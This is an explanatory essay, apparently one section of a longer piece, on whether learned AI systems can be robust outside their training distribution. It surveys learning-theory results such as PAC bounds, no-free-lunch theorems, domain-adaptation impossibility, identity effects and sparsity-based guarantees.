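# Is robustness outside the training distribution impossible for learned AI systems, or only hard?

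## What would it mean for a learned system to be robust outside its training distribution?

A learned AI system gets its behaviour from examples rather than from rules written by a programmer. To build a classifier that tells photos of cats from photos of dogs, engineers collect labelled photos, start with a neural network whose millions of adjustable numbers are random, and adjust those numbers until the network's answers match the labels. They train language models similarly, using the next word of a text as the label. People then use the system on unlabelled inputs, some of which differ from anything in the training set. Robustness outside the training distribution means, roughly, that the system still behaves acceptably on those inputs. Whether that is possible depends a lot on how one makes this definition precise.

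### What the standard guarantee covers

Statisticians model the source of the examples as a probability distribution, the training distribution, and treat each training example as an independent random draw from it. As long as new inputs come from that same distribution, learning theory has had a guarantee since the 1980s, which Aaronson, Lee and Li (2026), in *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, restate. Take a set $\mathcal{H}$ of rules that the system could learn, and suppose that one of them is the true rule. Then there is a constant $C$ such that

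$$m \ge \frac{C\,\mathrm{VCdim}(\mathcal{H})}{\epsilon}\log\frac{1}{\delta\epsilon}$$

examples are enough for the following: with probability at least $1-\delta$, every rule in $\mathcal{H}$ that fits all the examples errs on at most a fraction $\epsilon$ of new draws. $\mathrm{VCdim}(\mathcal{H})$, the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, measures flexibility. It is the size of the largest collection of inputs that the rules in $\mathcal{H}$ can label in every possible way.

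The proof relies on inaccurate rules being likely to make mistakes in training. A rule that errs on 1% of draws has about a 1 in 23,000 chance of getting through 1,000 examples without a mistake. (Modern networks do generalise to fresh draws in practice but, as Aaronson and colleagues acknowledge, they are far too flexible for the bound to explain why.) The argument only works if the rule's mistakes had a chance to show up in training. Suppose every training photo has a red pixel in the top-left corner. A network that learned "cat or dog, but swap the answers if that pixel is yellow" would fit the data perfectly, and the theorem does not rule it out. The philosopher Nelson Goodman's "grue" puzzle of 1946 has the same structure.

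The guarantee weakens gradually before it fails. Aaronson and colleagues define $\rho$ as the smallest ratio of training probability to probability in use, across all events that have probability at least $\epsilon$ in use. The number of examples needed grows by a factor of roughly $1/\rho$. If some type of input makes up 10% of cases in use but only 0.1% of the training distribution, $\rho$ is at most 0.01, and the bound requires at least a hundred times as many examples. If that type of input has probability zero in training, $\rho$ is zero and the bound is infinite.

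### Three kinds of shift

A distribution shift is any difference between the training distribution and the inputs a system receives in use. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, writes the error on a new distribution $Q$ as the error on the training distribution $P$ plus the change in error from $P$ to $Q$, $\mathcal{R}_Q(f)=\mathcal{R}_P(f)+\Delta_{P\to Q}(f)$. Classical theory deals with the error on $P$. How large the change can get depends on the kind of shift.

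Sometimes familiar inputs appear in new proportions. CelebA, a collection of celebrity photos, contains very few blond men. A network that learns to label hair as blond or not blond therefore tends to use "looks like a man" as a shortcut for "not blond", as *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) explains. The shortcut causes few errors on the original mix of photos but many more on a mix with more blond men.

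Other shifts bring inputs of a new kind. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, trained a network to find tumour tissue in microscope images from a few hospitals. It was right on 93.2% of new images from those hospitals but only 70.3% of images from a hospital not in the training set, probably because hospitals stain their slides differently. The new hospital's slides could also just be harder to classify. The team was able to test for this kind of difference with photos of wheat fields. When they added some images from the test countries to the training set, accuracy on those countries rose from 49.6% to 63.3%, so much of the drop in accuracy on the wheat photos came from unfamiliarity. They also chose their ten datasets for large drops, and left out several real shifts that barely reduced accuracy.

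Finally, an adversary may choose the inputs. An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered, often imperceptibly, to make the system err. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) still describes leading classifiers as vulnerable to catastrophic failure under changes that people can't see. This case differs from moving a classifier to a new hospital because an attacker searches for inputs that the classifier gets wrong, so a failure that would almost never occur by chance can occur every time. The threat model is the set of inputs or changes that the attacker may use.

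Only some shifts involve out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, meaning inputs that had zero or negligible probability under the training distribution. A photo of a blond man isn't OOD for a model trained on CelebA, because the dataset contains a few. Images from an unfamiliar scanner and carefully altered photos usually are OOD. Other shifts change the right answers, which Zhao lists as concept shift. If a new law makes last year's legal advice wrong, the system needs new information, however well it handles unfamiliar inputs.

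### Why "outside" is a matter of probability

One way to define "outside" the training distribution is to treat the training examples as a cloud of points and call an input outside when it lies beyond the cloud. The cloud is usually defined exactly as the convex hull, the set of all weighted averages of the training points. A photo, for example, is a point with one coordinate for each pixel value. Under this definition, a model interpolates when it predicts for inputs inside the hull and extrapolates when they lie beyond it.

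In high dimensions, this definition puts nearly everything outside. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, start from a theorem about points spread evenly through a $d$-dimensional ball. As $d$ grows, a new point almost surely falls outside the hull of the existing points unless there are more than about $2^{d/2}/d$ of them. For $d=100$ that is about 11 trillion examples, and even a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 coordinates. The intuition, given in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020), is that most of the volume of a high-dimensional region lies close to its boundary. In the standard image collections MNIST, CIFAR and ImageNet, Balestriero and colleagues found that the share of test images inside the hull fell exponentially as they used more pixels.

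These test images came from the same source as the training images, and networks classify them well. So a point can lie outside the hull and still be an ordinary draw that the classical guarantee covers. A point can also lie inside the hull without being an ordinary draw. The pixel-by-pixel average of a cat photo and a dog photo from the training set is inside the hull by definition, but it looks like a double exposure and would not appear in a collection of ordinary photos.

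The convex hull of the training data may be a more useful boundary in the space of a network's internal features than in raw pixels, but the evidence conflicts. Balestriero and colleagues took 30 random coordinates out of the 512 in one layer of a trained network and found only 1% of ImageNet test images inside the hull. In *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, Bonnasse-Gahot (2022) found most test images inside the hull in the last hidden layer of typical networks, and also found that closeness to the training data predicts accuracy better than hull membership does. That fits with *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets* (2021), which reports that the CIFAR-10 test images are outside the hull in raw pixel space, but not very far from it. Either way, hull membership is a poor guide to whether a network will fail.

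Defining "outside" by low probability avoids these problems, but even when the definition is clear, its application to a particular input remains uncertain. Nobody can write down the probability that a given photo or sentence had under the training distribution, because we have only a sample from it.

### What the system would have to achieve

The most ambitious goal is for the system to give the right answer on every input. This is trivially impossible unless the test environments are restricted in some way. Zhao points out that an unrestricted collection includes environments with arbitrary labels, so the same input can be labeled "cat" in one and "dog" in another.

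A more modest goal is for the system to do nothing harmful on any input, however badly it does the task. A language model that meets a bizarre request may give a useless reply so long as it doesn't give a dangerous one. Since most inputs have few right answers and many harmless ones, this goal might be achievable where correctness is not. *The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, 2026) sets separate formal limits on how often an agent performs poorly and how often it violates a constraint. It also requires competence and good conduct to occur together, which rules out a system that is harmless only because it refuses every request.

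The least demanding goal is abstention, where the system detects inputs on which its answer would be unreliable and either declines to answer or hands the case to a person. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) proves that if the familiar and unfamiliar distributions can vary freely enough, no method detects unfamiliar inputs with uniform reliability. Even abstention therefore requires assumptions about which inputs may occur. Some systems also have no fallback if they abstain, such as a car that must keep steering at motorway speed.

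Each goal also has an average and a worst-case version. The comment-toxicity classifier that Koh and colleagues tested was right 92.2% of the time on average. When they split the comments by the demographic group mentioned and by whether the comment was toxic, accuracy in the worst cell was 56.0%. For adversaries, Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018), in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, set the two versions side by side. With $h$ the learned rule and $f$ the true one, ordinary error is

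$$\mathbb{P}\big(h(X)\neq f(X)\big),$$

and robust error is

$$\mathbb{P}\big(\exists z:\ \|z\|\le\varepsilon,\ h(X+z)\neq f(X+z)\big).$$

The robust version averages over the starting inputs $X$, which still come from the training distribution, and takes the worst case only over small changes $z$ to them. Full worst-case robustness, by contrast, means correct or harmless behaviour on every input in a stated set.

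Some definitions of robustness fall between average-case and worst-case performance. *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (2022) proposes requiring correct answers under most changes to an input, say 99% of them, instead of all. The rationale is that a few rare changes account for much of the downside of worst-case training. Defining "most" requires a probability distribution over the changes, and *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (2025) addresses the common case in which that distribution is unknown.

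"This system is robust" has no definite meaning until someone specifies the inputs, the permitted changes and the acceptable failure rate. Majumdar calls a robustness claim without a named distribution and set of changes semantically incomplete, and a short calculation shows why. If an agent fails on even one task, and that task replaces a share $\eta$ of its workload, its failure rate becomes at least $\eta$. An agent that met a 1% limit on failures will therefore exceed it once the task replaces slightly more than 1% of the workload. Majumdar describes the required shift as arbitrarily small, but this overstates the result because the proof needs a shift larger than the acceptable failure rate.

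### Four things that "impossible" can mean

In 2018, when attackers were beating nearly every published defence, Bubeck and colleagues listed four mutually exclusive explanations: no robust classifier exists, finding one takes too much data, finding one takes too much computation, or nobody has hit on the right algorithm yet. Degwekar, Nakkiran and Vaikuntanathan (2019), in *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results*, worked with a list of five, adding the case where a robust classifier exists but takes too long to run. Both lists concern small changes to familiar inputs. Once they have to cover unfamiliar inputs too, and once somebody has to decide whether to rely on the result, the claim of impossibility comes in four forms:

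1. No robust system exists.
2. A robust system exists, but the training data don't single it out from others that fit them equally well.
3. The data single it out, but no feasible training finds it.
4. Training finds it, but nobody can verify that it has.

The strongest of these claims is that no robust system exists, and a single robust system would refute it. Bubeck and colleagues, like Degwekar and colleagues, point out that people seem to classify natural images robustly, with a low but nonzero error rate. If they do, a robust system for such images is hard to build but not impossible. This argument is weaker for tasks that people can't do. A robust classifier is also of little use if it would take an astronomical time to answer, and Degwekar and colleagues construct tasks for which every robust classifier is that slow.

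Training data can lack a little of the information a learner needs to be robust, or all of it. For small changes to familiar inputs, the shortage looks mild, because Bubeck and colleagues prove that, for a broad set of tasks, if a robust classifier exists then relatively few examples suffice to identify it, given unlimited computing time. For inputs that had zero probability in training, the shortage is total. Zhao shows this by comparing two possible worlds that agree on everything the training distribution can produce but differ in some region beyond it. The learner receives the same data in both worlds and so behaves the same way in both, which means it must be wrong in that region in at least one of them. Robustness there is "merely hard" if something other than the existing examples can supply the missing information, such as wider data collection or an inductive bias (whatever makes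 a learning method prefer one of several rules that fit the same data) that happens to suit the world.

Bubeck and colleagues construct a learning task that a simple linear rule solves if robustness isn't required, and for which a modest amount of data is enough to determine a robust rule. Yet any algorithm that works only from statistical summaries of the data, as most known learning methods do, needs exponentially many queries to find that robust rule. Degwekar and colleagues get similar results from cryptography. They also prove that any task of this type would yield a working cryptographic tool, and they would be very surprised if classifying ordinary images did that. If they are right, an efficient algorithm for learning robust rules on natural tasks exists, and the difficulty is finding it. Adversarial training, which trains a network on inputs chosen to make it fail, is one attempt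 at such an algorithm.

Verification is a different sort of obstacle, because a system can be robust without anyone being able to prove it. *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* (2023) shows that, for a standard type of network, proving that no adversarial example exists within a given distance of an input is coNP-complete. Most computer scientists expect that no method can solve such problems quickly in every case. This doesn't make verification impossible. *Cascading Robustness Verification* notes that complete methods always return a definite yes or no if given enough time, and a hardness result about all networks still allows particular networks to be easy to check. Verification is only hard if engineers can check the systems they want to use, over the inputs that matter, with the time and computing power they have. If they can't, they have no way to tell a robust system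 from a fragile one that has passed the same tests.

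## Does training data leave behaviour elsewhere undetermined?

Many rules fit any finite set of examples, and those rules can give different outputs for every input outside the set, so a robust system and a fragile one can pass the same tests. This is the most general argument against robustness outside the training distribution. It applies to every learning method, not just neural networks, and doesn't depend on an attacker. The logic is sound, but it is less clear how much follows, since no learning method works from data alone.

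### From grue to the red pixel

In Goodman's puzzle, every emerald that anyone has examined is green, so we expect the ones miners dig up next year to be green too. In the version that Aaronson and colleagues use, "grue" means green until 1 January 2030 and blue after that. Every emerald examined so far is also grue, so the same observations fit the prediction that emeralds will be blue in 2031.

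A preference for simple hypotheses doesn't by itself rule out "grue". Goodman pointed out that what counts as simple depends on the vocabulary one starts with, and looking at more emeralds doesn't help anyone choose a vocabulary. Let "bleen" mean blue until 2030 and green afterwards. People who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" as their basic colour words would have to define "green" as "grue until 2030 and bleen afterwards", so "green" would look as contrived to them as "grue" does to us.

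The red-pixel example has the same structure. Let $x_1$ be 0 for a photo of a cat and 1 for a photo of a dog, and let $x_2$ be 0 if the top-left pixel is red and 1 if it is yellow. One rule outputs $x_1$, and another outputs $x_1 \oplus x_2$, where $\oplus$ ("exclusive or", or XOR) gives 1 when exactly one of the two values is 1. If the pixel is red in every training photo, $x_2$ is always 0. Since $x_1 \oplus 0 = x_1$, both rules are right on all the training data. When the pixel is yellow, $x_1 \oplus 1 = 1 - x_1$, so the rules disagree on every photo. Adding more red-pixel photos to the training data doesn't help choose between them. Neither rule is obviously simpler for a network, because a network can represent both almost equally easily.

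Yet if one pixel in a photo of a cat turned yellow, ordinary networks would presumably still correctly label it a cat, even though photos with a yellow pixel had probability zero in training. So in easy cases, at least, something other than the data determines the right rule.

### No free lunch, and what it assumes

Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, turned the observation that many rules fit the data into a theorem, one of the no-free-lunch theorems. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*, illustrate it with bowls of oatmeal. Each bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not, which makes eight possible bowls. If you have tasted six of them, there are four ways to label the other two as tasty or not, all consistent with what you have tasted. Whatever you predict for those two bowls,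 you are completely right in one of the four cases, half right in two and completely wrong in one. Averaged over the four cases, every method of prediction therefore has an error of exactly 1/2 on those bowls, even one that bets against every pattern in the data.

In general, for any learning algorithm $A$ and any training sample $S$ of $n$ examples that doesn't exhaust the possible inputs,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}\sim\mathcal{U},\,S\sim\mathcal{D}^n}\big[L_{\mathcal{D}\setminus S}(A(S))\big]=\tfrac12 .$$

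Here $\mathcal{D}$ is one possible way for inputs and labels to occur, $L_{\mathcal{D}\setminus S}$ is the error rate on inputs not in the sample, and $\mathcal{U}$ is a uniform distribution over all possibilities for $\mathcal{D}$. Cross-validation is the standard practice of choosing the method that does best on held-out data. Wolpert concluded that, on this average, it does no better than "anti-cross-validation", which chooses the method that does worst.

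The theorem's result depends almost entirely on the uniform distribution. As Sterkenburg and Grünwald explain, using this distribution amounts to assuming that the next label is a coin flip however many examples one has seen, so the theorem shows that all methods are equally good in a universe where learning is impossible. They also report a point from the philosopher Gerhard Schurz about the version of the theorem for predicting endless sequences. In that version, the uniform distribution gives probability 1 to the set of sequences that no computer program can generate, so someone who adopts it is certain in advance that the world has no usable pattern.

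Wolpert argued that anyone who thinks their favourite algorithm is better must prove that the world suits it. He never claimed that all algorithms perform equally well in practice. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that Wolpert must justify his use of the uniform distribution, and this seems right.

Another problem with using the theorem against OOD robustness specifically is that it concerns inputs that were not in the training sample, and a new photo from the same source as the training photos is usually one of those. If the theorem implied that networks can't be robust outside the training distribution, it would also imply that they can't classify new photos from inside it, which they do every day.

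A weaker result than Wolpert's does not assume a uniform distribution. For any algorithm that works only from data, there is some situation in which it does badly and another such algorithm does well. So every such algorithm has an inductive bias, and for each bias there are learnable tasks that it gets wrong. This is enough to show that nobody can build a general-purpose learner whose behaviour on unseen inputs is right whatever the world is like.

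### Seeing the new inputs without their labels

A learner sometimes has more to go on. A hospital that wants to use a tumour classifier trained elsewhere may have thousands of its own slides, just without a pathologist's labels. Researchers call this problem domain adaptation, and they commonly rely on some of the following assumptions:

- **Covariate shift:** the right label for any given input is the same in training and in use.
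- **Similar inputs:** the two distributions of inputs look alike to the rules that the learner is choosing from.
- **A shared good rule:** at least one of those rules has low error on both distributions.

*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) proves that covariate shift does not guarantee low error on new inputs when combined with similar inputs but no shared good rule, or with a shared good rule but dissimilar inputs. In either case, one can construct a pair of distributions such that, for every learner and any number of labelled training examples and unlabelled new ones, some labelling of the new inputs gives the learner an error of at least 1/2 with probability at least 1/2.

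A small example shows how the construction works. Suppose twelve evenly spaced points on a line are numbered 0 to 11. The training inputs are the odd-numbered points, all labelled 0, and the inputs in use are the even-numbered points. Any interval on the line contains the same number of odd and even points, give or take one, so the two distributions look alike to a learner that uses simple cut-offs. Suppose also that there are two possible worlds, one where every even point is labelled 0 and one where every even point is labelled 1. Covariate shift holds trivially in both, because no point occurs in both training and use. The learner receives the same data in both worlds and so gives the same answers. Each answer is right in exactly one world, so the two error rates add up to 1, and at least one of them is 1/2 or more.

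Most people would guess 0 for the even points because their neighbours are 0. This is a good guess, but it relies on the assumption that nearby points share labels, which nothing in the data confirms.

The result is less bleak than its title suggests, because similar inputs and a shared good rule are together enough. Write $P$ for the training distribution and $Q$ for the distribution in use. Earlier work by Ben-David and others had shown that every rule $h$ in the set $\mathcal{H}$ satisfies

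$$\big|\mathrm{err}_Q(h)-\mathrm{err}_P(h)\big|\le \lambda + d ,$$

where $\lambda$ is the smallest total error, on $P$ and $Q$ together, of any single rule in $\mathcal{H}$. To get $d$, take every set of inputs on which some two rules in $\mathcal{H}$ disagree, find the largest difference between its probabilities under $P$ and $Q$, and double it.

However, $d$ is often large in cases where nothing should go wrong. The rules $x_1$ and $x_1\oplus x_2$ disagree exactly on the yellow-pixel photos, which have probability 0 in training and, if the pixel is now always yellow, probability 1 in use. So $d$ is 2, its largest possible value, and the bound is useless. Aaronson and colleagues say the condition is virtually never met in the cases people care about.

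Using the unlabelled inputs more cleverly doesn't solve this problem. A popular method gives extra weight to the training examples that most resemble the new inputs. Ben-David and colleagues describe one task where this reduces the error from 1 to nearly 0, and another where it raises the error from 0 to nearly 1. Nothing in the learner's data distinguishes these two tasks. Ben-David and Urner later found, in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, that even under very strong assumptions linking the two distributions, the total number of examples needed grows without limit as the number of possible inputs grows. Most of those examples can be unlabelled, which makes them easier to obtain.

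### Two failures on simple rules

There are also impossibility results for simple, natural rules and for networks of a standard kind, not just for contrived cases that engineers don't worry about, such as labels that alternate between neighbouring points.

*Generalizing Outside the Training Set* (Brugiapaglia, Liu and Tupper, 2020) studies identity effects, where the right answer depends on whether two things are the same. Suppose the examples label AA, GG and LL as good words, and AG, GL and LM as bad ones. Most people will immediately say that YY is good and YZ is bad, although neither letter appears in the examples. Many learning algorithms provably cannot make this inference.

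The proof is short. Let $L(D,w)$ be the rating that an algorithm gives to the word $w$ after training on the data $D$. Let $\tau$ be the operation that swaps Y and Z whenever they appear as the second letter of a word, and otherwise does nothing. If the training words contain neither letter, $\tau$ leaves the data unchanged, so $\tau(D)=D$. Suppose also that applying $\tau$ to the training data and the test word together never changes the rating, so $L(\tau(D),\tau(w))=L(D,w)$. Then, since $\tau$ turns YY into YZ,

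$$L(D,\mathrm{YZ})=L(\tau(D),\tau(\mathrm{YY}))=L(D,\mathrm{YY}).$$

The algorithm has to give both words the same rating, so it is wrong about at least one of them.

Whether a real network meets the condition on the algorithm depends on how engineers encode the letters. In a one-hot encoding every letter has its own input unit, which is 1 for that letter and 0 for all others. Swapping Y and Z then just swaps two units, and if the initial weights are random and independent, nothing in standard training distinguishes those units. (Because the weights are random, the ratings for YY and YZ have the same probability distribution rather than being exactly equal, and *Generalization Limits of Graph Neural Networks in Identity Effects Learning* (2023) restates the theorem in those terms.)

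The experiments match the theory. Brugiapaglia and colleagues trained networks with one, two and three hidden layers on the words AA to XX and 48 mismatched words, and repeated the procedure 40 times with new training sets. With one-hot encoding, the ratings of new words showed no sign of the identity rule. The team then changed only the encoding, so that each letter turned on three of the 26 units and different letters could share units. These networks rated YY and ZZ above YZ and ZY, though the ratings were far from perfect.

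Tupper and Shahriari (2016) had concluded in an earlier paper, *Which Learning Algorithms Can Generalize Identity-Based Rules to Novel Inputs?*, that such algorithms fail unless they train on virtually all possible inputs. In his talk *Generalization limits of deep neural networks in identity effects learning*, Brugiapaglia described an extension of the impossibility theorem to recurrent and graph networks, and a theorem giving conditions under which some graph networks can generalise the rule.

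These results don't establish a limit on today's large models, because the proof needs a swap that leaves the training data unchanged, and richer data allows fewer such swaps. Ordinary text contains Y and Z in an enormous number of words, where they are used quite differently, so swapping them would change the training data of a language model trained on such text, and the theorem doesn't apply.

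The other result comes from science. *Out-of-Domain Generalization in Dynamical Systems Reconstruction* (Göring, Hess and colleagues, 2024) studies networks trained to recover the law governing a changing system from recordings of it. Many systems have several possible long-run behaviours. A model neuron, for example, may settle into rest or into repeated firing, depending on its starting state. The starting states that lead to one such behaviour form its basin of attraction. If all the recordings come from one basin, can a network learn what happens in the others?

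Göring and colleagues prove that data from one basin aren't enough for a learner with no built-in knowledge, meaning one that may choose any smooth law. Given a technical condition on the unseen region, infinitely many such laws fit the observed basin perfectly but are wrong elsewhere by at least some fixed amount. They then tested three leading methods on the Duffing oscillator, a textbook system, set up to have two basins. They trained each method 50 times on four trajectories from one basin. The models reproduced the training trajectories but failed in the other basin. More data from the same basin made no difference, but adding data from the other one quickly fixed the problem.

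They also describe a method, SINDy, that needs almost no data because a scientist supplies the information the data lacks. The scientist lists candidate terms, such as powers of the variables, and SINDy builds the law from them. If the list contains the right terms, a single trajectory from one basin is enough to get the law right everywhere, unless that trajectory happens to satisfy a particular kind of algebraic equation. If the list omits the Duffing equation's cubic term, the recovered law is at best correct near the data. Listing every term imaginable doesn't solve this, because with too many terms, many laws fit the data again.

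### Inductive bias as the missing ingredient

SINDy illustrates the general reply to Goodman's argument. Data alone never determine which rule is learned, but learning doesn't require that, because every learning method also has an inductive bias that favours some rules over others. Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue that many standard algorithms should be seen as taking two inputs, the data and a set of candidate rules. Learning theory can then justify an algorithm relative to that set, without a proof that the universe is suited to learning in general.

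In a neural network the bias is harder to see, because nobody writes it down as a list. It comes from the architecture, the encoding of the inputs, the initial weights and the training procedure. Some researchers also try to add a bias deliberately, for instance towards patterns that stay the same across several training environments. In all these cases, robustness depends on whether the bias happens to suit the inputs the system will meet.

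A learner's preference for simple functions can easily favour the wrong answer outside the training data. Some researchers have suggested that this preference explains why networks do so well on ordinary new data. But Göring and colleagues found that recurrent networks, when initialised in the usual way, start out with a single resting state, so the same kind of preference works against the correct answer, which has two basins of attraction. They also took 20 networks that had already learned both basins correctly and trained them further on data from just one. Error in the other basin rose about twentyfold, while error in the first barely changed. So standard training can move a network from a rule that is right everywhere to one that is right only where there are data.

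Dakhmouche and Gorji (2025), in *Why Can't Neural Networks Master Extrapolation?*, give an example of how the same bias can help or hurt. They show that networks built from two common types of unit (tanh and sigmoid) approach a constant output exponentially fast as the input moves away from the training range. That bias suits a tanh curve, which flattens out, better than a sine wave. When they combined subnetworks of different depths instead, the average squared error outside the range fell from 1.172 to 0.082 on the sine wave but rose from 0.0018 to 0.0076 on the tanh curve. On real electricity data, the new design helped a good deal over the shortest range they tested (11.5 against 15.0) and hardly at all over the longest (12.0 against 12.2).

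Appealing to "inductive bias" therefore doesn't settle anything unless we specify which bias we mean and what it guarantees under which shifts. Aaronson and colleagues try to do this in their paper.

### What a bias towards sparse rules guarantees

Their starting point is the weight ratio $\rho$, which limits how much rarer an event can be in training than in use. Suppose a rule errs on at least a fraction $\epsilon$ of inputs in use. By the definition of $\rho$, the same rule must err on at least a fraction $\rho\epsilon$ of training draws. The classical proof only needs bad rules to make mistakes in training at some known rate, so it still works with $\rho\epsilon$ in place of $\epsilon$, and

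$$m\ge\frac{C\,\mathrm{VCdim}(\mathcal{H})}{\epsilon\rho}\log\frac{1}{\delta\epsilon\rho}$$

examples are enough.

When $\rho=0$, the theorem guarantees only that a bad rule's training error is at least zero, which is true of every rule. The rule $x_1\oplus x_2$ is wrong on every yellow-pixel photo and no red-pixel photo, so no number of red-pixel photos will reveal its errors. Nearly every interesting case of OOD generalisation involves inputs of probability zero, so this version of the theorem is of limited use.

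To do better, Aaronson and colleagues describe each input by $n$ features and call a rule $k$-sparse if it depends on at most $k$ of them. Write $\mathrm{Feat}(h)$ for the features that a rule $h$ uses. Assume that the true rule $f$ is $k$-sparse, and let the learner consider only $k$-sparse rules. Let $d$ now stand for the VC-dimension of the rules available on any fixed choice of $k$ features. Then, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, a sample of size

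$$m \approx \frac{d+k\log n}{\epsilon}$$

has the following property with high probability. Every $k$-sparse rule $h$ that fits the sample errs on at most a fraction $\epsilon$ of inputs, both in training and under every other distribution that agrees with the training distribution on $\mathrm{Feat}(h)\cup\mathrm{Feat}(f)$. The remaining features can change in any way at all, including to values that never occurred in training.

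The proof has two steps. First, whether $h$ and $f$ disagree on an input depends only on the features that at least one of them uses. If those features have the same joint distribution in training and in use, $h$ and $f$ are equally likely to disagree in both, so low error in training means low error in use. Second, the classical bound limits the error in training. The features a rule uses can be chosen in at most $n^k$ ways, and searching over these choices adds the term $k\log n$ to the bound.

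The bound is encouragingly low for a small colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, which has $n=3072$ values. With $k=10$, $d=20$, $\epsilon=0.01$ and natural logarithms, $k\log n$ is about 80, the numerator is about 100, and the bound is about 10,000 examples. Doubling the number of features adds only about 700. Linear rules that may use all 3,072 values have a VC-dimension of 3,073, so the same rough calculation gives about 307,000 examples, and a change in any one of those values could then undermine the guarantee.

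The match on the relevant features doesn't have to be exact. If the weight ratio, computed on those features alone, is at least $r$, the theorem still holds with $r\epsilon$ in place of $\epsilon$ in the sample size. When no sparse rule is perfect, another version of the theorem bounds the error by $(\mathrm{opt}+\lambda)/r+\epsilon$, where $\mathrm{opt}$ is the lowest training error that any rule in the class achieves. The $\lambda$ is the same quantity as in the domain-adaptation bound, so the theorem still depends on the existence of one rule that does well on both the training and test distributions.

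In the red-pixel case with $k=1$, the rule $x_1\oplus x_2$ is not a candidate because it uses two features. The learner picks $x_1$, and the guarantee covers yellow-pixel photos. With $k=2$, both rules are candidates and both fit the data. The theorem still holds, but its guarantee for $x_1\oplus x_2$ covers only distributions in which the pixel is still red. This is why the condition has to include $\mathrm{Feat}(h)$. Keeping the features that matter the same isn't enough, because the learned rule may rely on others.

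### Where the guarantee stops

Goodman would have objected that sparsity is relative to a list of features, and that we can change the list. If we replace $x_1$ with a new feature $z = x_1\oplus x_2$ and keep $x_2$, the bad rule becomes $z$, which uses one feature, while the good rule becomes $z\oplus x_2$, which uses two. A learner that prefers sparse rules will then choose the bad one. Aaronson and colleagues acknowledge this. They assume that the world comes to us through distinguished features, such as the separate channels of sight and hearing. This is plausible for a person but much less obvious for a network that processes photos, since whether a photo shows a cat doesn't depend on ten particular pixels.

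Another version of the result doesn't depend on individual coordinates. It allows a rule to use any $k$ directions in the space of inputs, where a direction is a weighted sum of the original values. This is closer to how neural networks work, since their first layer computes weighted sums. But the added flexibility requires more examples. In the paper's bound for a broad family of such rules, the term for choosing the directions grows with $kn$ instead of $k\log n$. In the image example, that term is about 30,000 instead of 80, which means roughly three million examples instead of ten thousand.

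Using directions also brings back the red-pixel problem. The rule "answer 1 if $x_1+x_2$ is between 0.5 and 1.5" uses a single direction, and for values of 0 and 1 it is the same rule as $x_1\oplus x_2$. So limiting a rule to one direction, unlike limiting it to one feature, doesn't exclude the bad rule unless one also restricts what the rule may do with the sum. The theorem's matching condition fails when the pixel turns yellow, so the theorem is still correct but no longer applies to this shift.

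The matching condition is also a problem in practice because it covers only changes to irrelevant features, and many of the shifts that cause trouble affect relevant ones. When a new hospital stains its slides differently, for example, the colours and textures that a tumour classifier relies on change. Engineers also can't check the condition directly, because it involves the features that the true rule uses, and if they knew those features they would have less need to learn the rule from data.

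Real networks aren't guaranteed to be sparse in the required sense, because ordinary training doesn't limit the number of features they use. The hair-colour classifiers learned to use "looks like a man" as a shortcut for "not blond" because it was useful in training, although the true rule doesn't need that feature. Even when a sparse rule exists and the data are sufficient to identify it, the theorem doesn't give a method for finding it. Aaronson and colleagues list explicit algorithms for the version with directions as an open problem.

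They ran one experiment on real data. They trained simple linear classifiers on California census records to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, then tested them on Texas records. A penalty on the weights controlled how many of the 711 data columns each classifier used. With about 100 columns, accuracy (averaged over the two income groups) was 87.5% on Californians outside the training set and 86.8% on Texans. With about 700 columns, it was 87.6% on Californians but only 77.3% on Texans. An engineer who looked only at the California results would have seen no reason to prefer the classifier that used fewer columns.

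That fits the theory, but the full results suggest that the number of columns isn't the whole explanation. Accuracy in Texas fell by 3.9 points as the number of columns rose from about 100 to 672, and by another 5.6 points as it rose from 672 to 702. Relaxing the penalty also lets individual weights grow, which probably matters more at that end of the range than the 30 extra columns. Aaronson and colleagues describe the result only as an association between sparsity and performance. They compared the states one column at a time, so they didn't test the joint condition that the theorem requires.

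### Which impossibility claim survives

None of these results rules out a robust system. In the red-pixel case, the rule $x_1$ is robust. In the identity task, the rule people use is robust, and some networks partly learn it. In the Duffing system, the same architectures that failed when trained on one basin could represent both when Göring and colleagues trained them on both.

Training data alone don't distinguish a robust system from others that fit the data equally well. For inputs that had probability zero in training, this is a theorem, and it holds however large the sample from the training distribution. It applies to goals as well as labels, since different goals can lead to the same behaviour throughout training.

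Whether training data leaves behaviour elsewhere undetermined depends partly on the learner's inductive bias. A modest sample controls behaviour even on inputs that were impossible in training if the true rule is sparse, the learner considers only sparse rules, and the relevant features keep their distribution. These are assumptions about the world or the learner, and the training data can't confirm all of them.

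Evidence for such assumptions has to come from somewhere else. Physics can supply the list of terms for an oscillator. An engineer can photograph a few animals with a yellow pixel in the corner, which rules out $x_1\oplus x_2$ but leaves every rule that swaps its answers on some other feature that hasn't yet varied. One can also predict how a given type of network will handle the next shift from how it performed under past ones. Such a prediction may be very good, as it is for the yellow pixel, but it gives no guarantee for every input. The theorems also don't establish whether feasible training can find the robust rule, or whether anyone could verify that it has.

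## Must every classifier of high-dimensional inputs have adversarial examples?

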